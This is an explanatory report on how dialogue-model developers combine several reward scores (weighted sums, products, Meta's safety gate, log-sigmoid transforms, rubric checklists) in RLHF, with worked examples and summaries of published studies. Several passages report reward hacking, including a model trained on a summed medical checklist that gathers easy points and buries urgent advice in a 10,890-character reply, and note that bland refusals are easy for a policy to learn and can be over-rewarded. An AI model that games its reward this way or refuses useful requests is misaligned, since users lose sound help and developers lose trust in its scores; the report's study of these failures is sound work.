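# Combining several reward models with weights when training dialogue systems

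## Why is a dialogue model trained on more than one reward?

A dialogue model is a language model that answers people in conversation. It starts as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At that stage it may well follow a question with more questions, since that is a plausible continuation. Developers therefore train it further, first on example conversations to imitate and then usually with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, each reply receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

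Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous, trains a dialogue model using a score from a model of human judgement. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one stage in a training sequence that has since grown much longer, with further rounds of training on problems whose answers a program can check. Early RLHF used a single score for everything. Many developers now use separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and style, and must decide how to combine them into one number.

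### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user writes that a headache has lasted three days and asks whether they can take twice the dose printed on the packet. The *policy*, meaning the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over replies to a given conversation, could answer in many ways, including these four. Reply A explains the maximum daily dose, why exceeding it is dangerous and when a long headache calls for a doctor. Reply B declines to give medical advice, without offering anything else. Reply C is correct but vague. Reply D tells the user to take the double dose.

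Nobody knows how to write a formula for the quality of a dialogue model's reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two candidate replies at every turn to continue the conversation. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labelers to rank four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six.

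The comparisons then serve to train a *reward model*. This is typically a copy of a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number, the score r, for a conversation and a reply. The link between scores and human choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores reply A at 2.0 and reply B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the model much more than an expected one.

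The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. The OpenAI team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that replies written by its own labelers averaged zero.

### From a score to a changed policy

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy receives a prompt and samples a reply, and the reward model scores the whole reply once it is complete. Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including odd text unlike anything the raters ever saw. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the *reference model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

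reward for a reply = r − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference model to produce reply A, the logarithm is about 2.1. With β at 0.1, the deduction is 0.21, so the reward for A falls from 2.0 to 1.79.

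Developers differ considerably on how strong the KL penalty should be. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as reinforcement learning has shifted towards reasoning tasks, where many developers switch them off. This decline applies more to tasks with checkable answers than to dialogue scored by a learned reward model.

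A raw reward is still a poor guide for the update. If nearly every reply to an easy prompt earns about 3, a reply that earns 2.5 is weak, even though 2.5 looks high. Training therefore uses the *advantage*, which is how much better a reply scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that reply and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The two best-known algorithms get the expected score in different ways.

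Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT and the Anthropic assistant, trains another network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. This network is often about as large as the policy. If it predicts 1.2 for the headache question, reply A, with a reward of 1.79, has an advantage of about 0.6, though in a real run the figure differs from token to token. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once an update has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, say 20%, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

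Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced it for training on mathematics questions. The policy samples a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply competes with the others:

advantage of reply i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the four replies to the headache question, A to D, score 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.27, so the advantages are 1.18 for A, 0 for B, 0.39 for C and −1.57 for D. Training makes the full explanation more likely and the reckless answer less likely. The bare refusal scores exactly the group's mean, so its own score contributes nothing to the update.

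GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need a second large network. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it also suits reward models, because they too learn from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss as a separate term. However, it needs many samples for every prompt (DeepSeek used 64), and if all the replies in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from their scores. According to *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier samples, this happens most on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard, and when the policy's replies have become too similar.

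### Splitting the score

So far, each reply has had a single score to represent everything a rater might care about. Lambert calls this a compression of many dimensions into one. In the headache example, reply B is about as safe as a reply can be but almost useless, while reply D answers the question directly but could put someone in hospital. A single score can rank the two, but it doesn't show which of their faults affected it, or how much.

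This conflict occurs in dialogue generally. Bai and colleagues treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate qualities and collected data for each. Crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful reply in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The team observed that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on the provoking prompts. Refusing is also easier to learn than being useful, since the policy only has to recognise the request.

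Bai and colleagues nevertheless trained one reward model on a mixture of both datasets. The alternative is to keep the scores apart as *components* and combine them afterwards, most simply by a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a component, each *weight* wᵢ multiplies its component, and r is the *combined reward*, which replaces the single score in everything described above. Turning several scores into one is called *scalarisation*, and real systems also use rules other than addition. Suppose reply A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while the refusal, reply B, scores −1 and 2. With equal weights of 1, A wins by 3 to 1. With a weight of 4 on safety, B wins by 7 to 6. The order flips when safety weighs more than three times as much as helpfulness, because B is one point safer but three points less helpful. The weights thus set how much helpfulness a point of safety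 is worth, and the weighted sum uses the same rate in every conversation.

One benefit of training on several rewards is that a developer can choose a suitable source for each. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of training with rewards, lists sources that include human raters, other language models acting as judges, fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers. A few lines of code can check whether a reply keeps to a required format, so it would be wasteful to rely on a reward model to learn that rule from thousands of human preferences. Wu also describes work that replaces a single overall judgement with separate feedback on the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of each passage. Marking a specific sentence as false provides much more information for training than only preferring the other reply.

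Separate reward components are also easier to maintain. When the combined reward rises during training, a developer can see which component rose, and a faulty component can be replaced while the others stay. Bai and colleagues regretted having crowdworkers pick the worse reply when collecting harmlessness data, because the comparisons showed what to avoid but little about how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. They planned to collect new harmlessness data. A developer with two reward models can use such data to replace only the harmlessness model, though the weights may then need revisiting, whereas a single model trained on a mixture would have to be retrained even though it also scores helpfulness.

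### The case for one overall score

An overall preference score has the important advantage of needing no weights. A rater comparing two whole replies can strike a different balance each time. For its final evaluations, the OpenAI team instructed raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. But they were to prefer the more helpful reply if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as therapy, medicine, law or loan applications. No fixed set of weights can express that rule, because a weighted sum trades safety against helpfulness at the same rate for every request, whether it is for a limerick or for information about painkillers.

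Raters still make the trade-off, however, through their choices, where it is hard to see or change. The same OpenAI team had told its labelers to put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which was closer to what the team cared about. A developer who wants to correct a mismatch like that has no number to adjust and needs new instructions, new comparisons and a new reward model.

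Sometimes even the instructions don't specify the balance between goals. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and at one point roughly twenty people accounted for about 80% of the data. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both reflects that ratio to some degree. When an early version of the assistant proved too cautious, the team trained it on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which implicitly gave helpfulness more weight.

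Splitting the reward puts part of an existing trade-off into numbers that a developer can read and change, though the resulting rule is much cruder than a careful rater's judgement. The rest stays implicit because raters still decide what each component covers. For example, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who judged helpfulness that lying is not helpful, so their helpfulness data already reflects some honesty. A developer who added a separate honesty score would count some of that honesty twice.

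### Proxy and evaluation score

A reward, whether single or combined, is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality actually wanted. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, made by particular people on replies from particular models, and its scores can be wrong for anything outside that data. Even if every component measured its own quality perfectly, a combined reward could still be wrong because its weights are somebody's estimate of how much each quality matters.

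To find out whether training has improved the replies, a developer needs a measure that training did not push up directly. This report calls the separate measure, human or automatic, that a study treats as true quality the *evaluation score*. In the Anthropic work, crowdworkers compared replies from versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The team converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared them with the reward model's scores. Human comparisons are slow and expensive. As a cheaper check, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to judge it. They warned that two reward models made this way may share the same mistakes.

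The distinction matters because the two scores can diverge. Training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better replies is called *overoptimisation*, and only an evaluation score can reveal it. But an evaluation score is treated as true quality only by convention, and human raters also make mistakes. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with broken web links.

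## How are several scores turned into one reward?

Besides adding weighted scores, developers have multiplied scores, switched between them, and had a judge model weigh them. The choice of method can change which reply gets the highest reward, even when the scores are the same.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain with whatever is under the sink. Reply A explains how to mix two strong cleaning products, which would work quickly but give off toxic gas. Reply B suggests a plunger and then a single drain cleaner, with brief instructions for using it safely. Reply C tells the user to leave the drain alone and call a plumber. One reward model scores the replies for helpfulness and another for safety, both from 0 to 1. A gets 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, B gets 0.70 and 0.65, and C gets 0.30 and 0.98.

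| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.504 | A |
| helpfulness × safety | 0.095 | 0.455 | 0.294 | B |
| log of helpfulness + log of safety | −2.35 | −0.79 | −1.22 | B |
| safety if it is below 0.15, otherwise helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | B |
| safety alone | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | C |

The weighted sum is slightly higher for A than for B. A is 0.25 points more helpful, which adds 0.175 after weighting, and 0.55 points less safe, which subtracts 0.165. At these weights, one point of helpfulness makes up for 2.3 points of safety, however low the safety score already is. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, B would have scored higher. The other rules limit this kind of compensation in different ways.

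### Sparrow's sum and product

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, an early DeepMind dialogue model that could look up answers with Google Search. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a human identity. Crowdworkers sometimes chose the best of several replies, and these choices trained a preference reward model. At other times they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, then reported whether it had. These reports trained a rule reward model, which estimated how likely Sparrow was to have followed a given rule.

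During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's replies earned this reward:

reward = P + (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n − a·T − b·(1 if the reply is badly formatted, otherwise 0)

P is the preference score, R₁ to Rₙ are the scores for the n rules, and T is the length of the reply in tokens. The constant a is tiny, so it only slightly encourages shorter replies, while b is large enough to make a malformed reply a clear failure. The two reward models had different output ranges, so before adding their scores, the team normalised them by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. A score of 1 then means "one standard deviation better than usual" for both preference and rules.

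If safety were the only rule, and the running mean and spread matched those of the three drain replies, the normalised sum would give A −0.19, B 0.39 and C −0.20. B wins, but a strong score can still make up for a weak one. This becomes easier as rules are added, because each of n rules counts for only 1/n of the rule term. With 23 rules, a reply that breaks one can still earn a high reward if people like it.

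Sparrow used a different formula when it answered questions. It generated eight candidate replies, four of them using search results, and showed the user the one with the highest value of:

σ(P − average P) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the function used in the Bradley–Terry model, and the scores are not normalised. The left-hand factor is therefore the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The right-hand factor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule.

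In a plain product like the one in the table, a score near zero keeps the total near zero whatever the other score is. A's safety score is 0.10, so even with perfect helpfulness its product could not exceed 0.10, far below B's 0.455. Sparrow's formula reduced the total less sharply because of the exponent 1/n. If a reply has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the geometric mean falls from 1 to about 0.82, while an ordinary average would fall to 0.96. The formula that chose Sparrow's final reply therefore penalized a single broken rule more than the one used in training, but not nearly enough to rule out the reply automatically.

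The team also trained versions of the model on different rewards, with search and reranking switched off. Training on preference alone greatly increased how often people preferred the model's replies to those of the baseline, a language model guided only by a prompt, but it also made the model break rules more often. Adding the rule scores to the reward reduced violations, as did adding training conversations designed to provoke them. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and people still clearly preferred the resulting model to the baseline. The choice of training conversations therefore mattered as well as the reward, presumably because rule scores have little effect on training when the model isn't breaking rules.

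The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. But it didn't get better at following the rules against medical advice, legal advice, insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes, including a shortage of data for these rules. Another was that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it. In that case, the preference score was rewarding some of the behaviour that the rule scores were meant to remove.

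### Llama 2-Chat's gate

Meta took another approach for its 2023 dialogue model, Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model has trouble learning both when they conflict. The results support the split, since the safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons but on only 56.2% of its helpfulness comparisons, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

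Instead of adding the two scores, Meta used one or the other:

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe replies, or if the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases

Meta tested the threshold of 0.15 on a set of safety comparisons, where it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that are flagged. Because the threshold is low, it would catch only 550 out of 1,000 unsafe replies, but it would flag only about 68 safe replies by mistake. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe reply that the threshold misses gets its full helpfulness score. Meta tagged the riskiest prompts so that the safety score would apply to them regardless of the threshold. Unsafe replies are rarer on everyday prompts than in a safety test set,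 so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flagged replies there.

In the drain example, response A's safety score of 0.10 is below the 0.15 threshold, so A gets that score as its reward. B and C get their helpfulness scores, and B's reward is the highest. If the prompt has a tag, all three responses get their safety scores instead, and the response that suggests a plumber gets the highest reward.

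The gate rules out compensation in a stricter sense than a product does, because only one component counts at a time. This has some odd effects. On a tagged prompt, being useful earns nothing, so a bland refusal can beat a careful answer that is slightly riskier. On an untagged prompt, extra safety above the threshold earns nothing. If A's safety score rose from 0.10 to 0.16, its reward would jump from 0.10 to 0.95 and it would beat B easily. The outcome for such replies depends on small errors in the safety model. (Constrained training also sets a minimum for a component, but adjusts a weight gradually to enforce it.)

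After choosing a score, Meta converted it from the 0–1 range back to an unbounded scale with the logit function, the inverse of σ, and then normalised it. This doesn't change which reply scores highest, but Touvron and colleagues found it important for stable training and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. In human evaluations of helpfulness, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. That result reflects the whole training process, including more than a million new human comparisons, so it doesn't isolate the gate's contribution.

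### Adding logarithms to approximate "and"

Sparrow's formulas and Meta's gate were practical choices. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead derived a rule from a definition of what training should achieve.

Suppose that a reply y is either good or not, and that P(good) is the probability that it is good. A reasonable goal is to keep the reference model's distribution over replies but shift it towards replies that are likely to be good:

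target(y) ∝ reference(y) × P(good)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If training maximises some score u with this penalty, a standard result gives the ideal policy:

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × e^(u/β)

The two expressions are the same if u = log P(good), so the score to maximise is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good.

A reward model's raw score isn't enough to calculate that probability, because Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero point. Wang's team defined a reply as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen benchmark reply. For harmlessness, the benchmark could be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". If the reply scores r and the benchmark scores b, the Bradley–Terry formula gives P(good) = σ(r − b). The transformed score is the log of this probability, log σ(r − b), so the method is called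 the *log-sigmoid transformation*.

With several components, the goal is a reply that is good in every respect. If the judgements about a given reply are independent of each other, the probability that it passes all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − b₁) + log σ(r₂ − b₂) + … + log σ(rₙ − bₙ)

Adding transformed scores therefore corresponds to a logical "and". If the scores in the drain example are the probabilities of beating each benchmark, this rule puts the replies in the same order as the product does, with B first.

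Adding the raw scores would give a different result. A helpfulness of 0.95 and a safety of 0.10 correspond to raw scores of about 2.9 and −2.2 relative to the benchmarks, for a total of 0.7. B's total is 1.5 and C's is 3.0, so C wins. Raw scores have no upper limit, and C's safety score is high enough to outweigh its unhelpfulness. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed 0, which limits how much an excellent component can contribute.

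The transformation also reduces the reward for improving replies that already score well. Suppose one reply has a 99% chance of beating the benchmark and another has a 99.9% chance. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better reply over the other by about 10, compared with the reference model. Training on transformed scores multiplies them by only about 1.01. Reward models are probably not accurate enough to tell two such replies apart, so the tenfold shift would mostly reflect noise.

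Far below the benchmark, the transformed score is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so a gain in one very poor component still offsets a loss in another nearly point for point. The independence assumption can also fail, since a rater who spots a dangerous error may well call the reply both unsafe and unhelpful. Separate reward models can't capture this dependence because each covers only its own quality.

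Wang's team tested the method on the helpful and harmless conversations that Bai and colleagues had collected, using small reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw scores, tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. They counted a reply as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

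The transformed scores produced more successes at every distance from the starting model. When the policy had moved only a little, there was little overoptimisation to prevent, so Wang and colleagues credit most of that gain to the "and" effect. When the policy moved further, training on the raw sum began to make replies worse, and the gap widened. The transformed scores also did better when the team skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 replies, which suggests the advantage isn't specific to the training algorithm. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as the reward models used in training, so they may share some mistakes.

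The benchmarks in this method have a similar effect to explicit weights. Lowering the safety benchmark, for example, makes most replies count as safe enough, so training concentrates on helpfulness. For reinforcement learning, the team set the helpfulness benchmark at the 75th percentile of the starting model's replies. They chose a fairly high value because the best weighted sum had also favoured helpfulness, with a weight of 0.6. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the benchmark without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without a benchmark made the results worse.

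### Checklists and judge models

Since 2025, many researchers have built rewards from *rubrics*, written checklists that often apply to a single prompt. A judge model, usually an off-the-shelf language model, checks the reply against the rubric. A rubric can easily contain thirty criteria, so how the scores are combined matters more.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two answers on questions in medicine and science. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

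reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ), where each c is 1 or 0

The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a typical pitfall 0.9. With these weights, meeting one important and one optional criterion fully makes up for missing an essential one. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. No one has to choose weights, but the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other, which may change from one reply to the next.

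Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It beat training on a judge's ratings without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Those margins show the value of having a rubric, not the difference between the two ways of combining its scores. The weights seemed to matter little. In one medical test, a model scored 38.8% when trained without the importance labels and 37.2% when trained with them. Gunjal and colleagues concluded that fixed weights give more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle and hard to tune. They did not test dialogue in general.

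Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide differences between replies. If the judge passes any score of at least 0.5, B meets both criteria in the drain example and wins under any positive weights. But A and C meet one each, so with equal weights the toxic recipe ties with the plumber reply. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a combined score ranks a whole group of replies correctly by the number of criteria each truly meets. With a small judge model, averaging the continuous scores ranked 75% of groups correctly on one dataset. Reducing the scores to yes or no cut this to 31%. The team got better results than with plain averaging by capping the continuous scores so that one extreme score could not decide the ranking.

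### When easy criteria pay for a missed hard one

The strongest evidence against summing a checklist comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which changed only how the criteria were combined. Its experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A judge model scored medical replies on the kind of checklist used in training ("coverage") and on separate criteria written by doctors. It scored dialogue replies on four general criteria, including whether the reply puts the main request first and leaves out needless material.

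| Reward | Medicine: coverage | Medicine: doctors' criteria | Dialogue: general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 45.6 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 | 45.9 |
| One overall rating from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 | 43.8 |

The medical figures are averages over three training runs, and the dialogue figures come from one. With a weighted sum, the medical model covered more of the checklist but did less than half as well on the doctors' criteria. A correct decision about emergency care is much harder to get right than a reminder to drink water but may earn no more reward, so the policy learns to collect the easy points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the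 advice to seek care in a long text.

Grouping the criteria removes much of this incentive. A reply earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so meeting the easy ones adds nothing if it misses a hard one. Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate items, and penalised needless tests, but the score on the doctors' criteria was 25.3, no better than before. With a larger weight, a missed criterion loses more points, but the policy can still make them up on other criteria. This was only one set of weights, and another might have worked better.

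How the criteria are combined explains only part of the loss in medicine. Grouping recovered about a third of it, and the overall rating recovered nearly 40%. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had seen a similar reversal in medicine and science, where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the original. They blamed rubrics that fail to mention important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also has a result that supports this explanation. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum, which asked the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. However, the new criterion closely resembles what the doctors' criteria test.

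The damage was also milder in dialogue than in medicine. Two judge models comparing pairs of dialogue replies without a rubric rated the model trained on the weighted sum above the untrained one. The trained model's lower score came mostly from repetition and unnecessary material. In creative and practical writing, training on the weighted sum improved the general score, but the researchers could not establish why.

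Other recent proposals use what is known about the criteria to change the sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) arranges the criteria in a graph of dependencies and uses it to adjust each criterion's score before adding. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a statistical model with two parameters per criterion: its difficulty and how sharply it separates better replies from worse ones. They treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. This makes sense if all the criteria measure the same quality, which is doubtful for helpfulness and safety.

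*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by a gate. The reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If safety is the only essential criterion in the drain example, A's reward drops to zero and B's is the highest, at 0.685. If helpfulness is also essential, C fails because it is unhelpful, and B fails because it meets both criteria only partly. All three replies then get zero, so they give GRPO no training signal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had this problem when it merged each medical checklist into a single pass-or-fail item. In about two thirds of the groups of sampled replies, every reply received the same reward.

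## Which trade-offs can a choice of weights produce?

Giving safety more weight in a weighted sum of rewards generally makes replies safer, but equal increases in weight can have unequal effects, and there are some replies that no choice of weights can produce.

Suppose a user shares a short story and asks for the chatbot's opinion. One reward model scores replies for candour and another for warmth. Reply A coldly lists the story's faults and scores 1 for candour and 0 for warmth. Reply B contains only praise and scores 0 for candour and 1 for warmth. Reply C contains a little criticism and a little praise, and scores 0.4 on both.

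### The policy that training aims for

The log-sigmoid transformation relied on a standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. To derive it for a weighted sum R(y), start from the quantity whose average over the policy's own replies training tries to maximise:

R(y) − β · log(policy(y) / reference(y))

Next, define a target distribution:

target(y) = reference(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

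Z is the sum of reference(y) × e^(R(y)/β) over all possible replies, which makes the target probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for R(y) gives β · log(target(y)/reference(y)) + β · log Z. When we substitute that into the first expression, the reference probabilities cancel, and the average becomes:

β · log Z − β · (KL divergence of the policy from the target)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the best policy. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same formula for a weighted sum of objectives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this optimum is unique and gives some probability to every reply the reference model can produce.

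Here are the optimal policies for the story example if the reference model is equally likely to give each of the three replies and β is 0.1:

| Weights (candour, warmth) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 1, 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The formula contains the weights only as w/β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. The ratio of the weights determines which replies score higher, while their overall size relative to β determines how far the policy moves towards the highest-scoring replies. Raising one weight therefore changes both the ratio and the overall size, unless the developer rescales the weights to keep their total fixed.

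The table also shows that the mix of replies can be sensitive to the weights and need not match their ratio. Weights in the ratio 60:40 produce 79% candid and 11% warm replies, or 96% and 2% if both weights are doubled. The odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((w₁ − w₂)/β), so at β = 0.1 each increase of 0.1 in w₁ − w₂ multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The discussion above describes the optimum, but the weights may have a different effect during training, depending on the algorithm. In GRPO, for example, doubling every weight doubles the rewards but also the standard deviation the algorithm divides by, so the advantages stay the same. The average score on each component also depends on how the components are correlated.

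### Balanced replies and balanced averages

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no component can be raised without lowering another. All three replies to the story are Pareto-optimal. Switching from C to A gains candour but loses warmth, and switching to B does the reverse.

A common objection to weighted sums is that they miss some Pareto-optimal outcomes, and for single replies this is correct. A's weighted reward is w₁, B's is w₂ and C's is 0.4 × (w₁ + w₂), which is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, so no positive weights can make C the best reply. In the example above, they can't even raise its probability over the 33% it had before training. If C scored 0.6 on both components, it would be the best reply whenever candour had between 40% and 60% of the total weight. Weighted sums miss a compromise only when it scores below the straight line between the extremes.

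The objection fails if the outcome is the policy's average score and the policy can choose replies at random. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both components, which beats C on both. C is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so nothing is lost if no weights select it. Mixing any two policies can give any average between theirs, so the set of possible averages is convex. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved for a finite setting without a KL penalty that positive weights can then reach every Pareto-optimal average.

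However, although mixing A and B can reach an average between them, maximising the weighted total does not select a particular mix. With equal weights, all A, all B and every mix of the two earn the same total. With any other weights, either all A or all B earns the most. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer a rule that measures how far each component falls short of its best achievable average, multiplies that shortfall by the component's weight, and minimises the largest result. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this rule gives 70% A and 30% B.

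Without a KL penalty, an even mix is also hard to maintain. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the more likely of two equally rewarded outcomes gets larger updates, so its lead grows as long as the policy still produces some worse outcomes. In their grid task with several equally good goals, GRPO put most of the probability on one, even with an exploration bonus. They did not test dialogue. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded outcomes. If the reference model gave A three times as often as B, the optimal policy under equal weights would too.

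An average of (0.5, 0.5) is also a poor description of what users get. Half the writers would get a cold list of faults and half would get empty praise, but a dashboard of average scores would look the same as if everyone had received a balanced reply. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, with the third reply at (0.49, 0.49). It proves that some mix of replies that win under particular weights can match any other reply's scores on average. It also notes that no method that scores replies only by weighted sums can favor the balanced reply over such a mix.

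A developer who wants C must score each reply separately, using a rule other than a weighted sum. For example, multiplying each reply's scores gives 0 for A and B and 0.16 for C, so C wins. The shortfall rule that Qiu and colleagues favour would not help, because it applies to the policy's average scores, and the policy would still mix A with B.

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to its replies. A chatbot that always picks the most likely next token does not meet this condition, because it always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Qiu and colleagues show that when policies are restricted in this way, there can be Pareto-optimal policies that no choice of weights produces. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that its convexity result relies on allowing every randomised policy.

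The policies a neural network can represent are another restricted class, because changing the network's parameters to improve one conversation also affects others. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that guarantees based on convexity do not carry over directly to such policies. A developer could reach the missing average scores by training two models and sending each conversation to one of them at random, but the individual replies would be just as one-sided. A cap on the KL divergence does not create this gap, because any mix of two policies within the cap is also within it.

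### Searching for good weights

Developers still have to choose the weights. They can try several and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues did with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They can also treat a weight as a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it during training until the corresponding reward component meets a set threshold.

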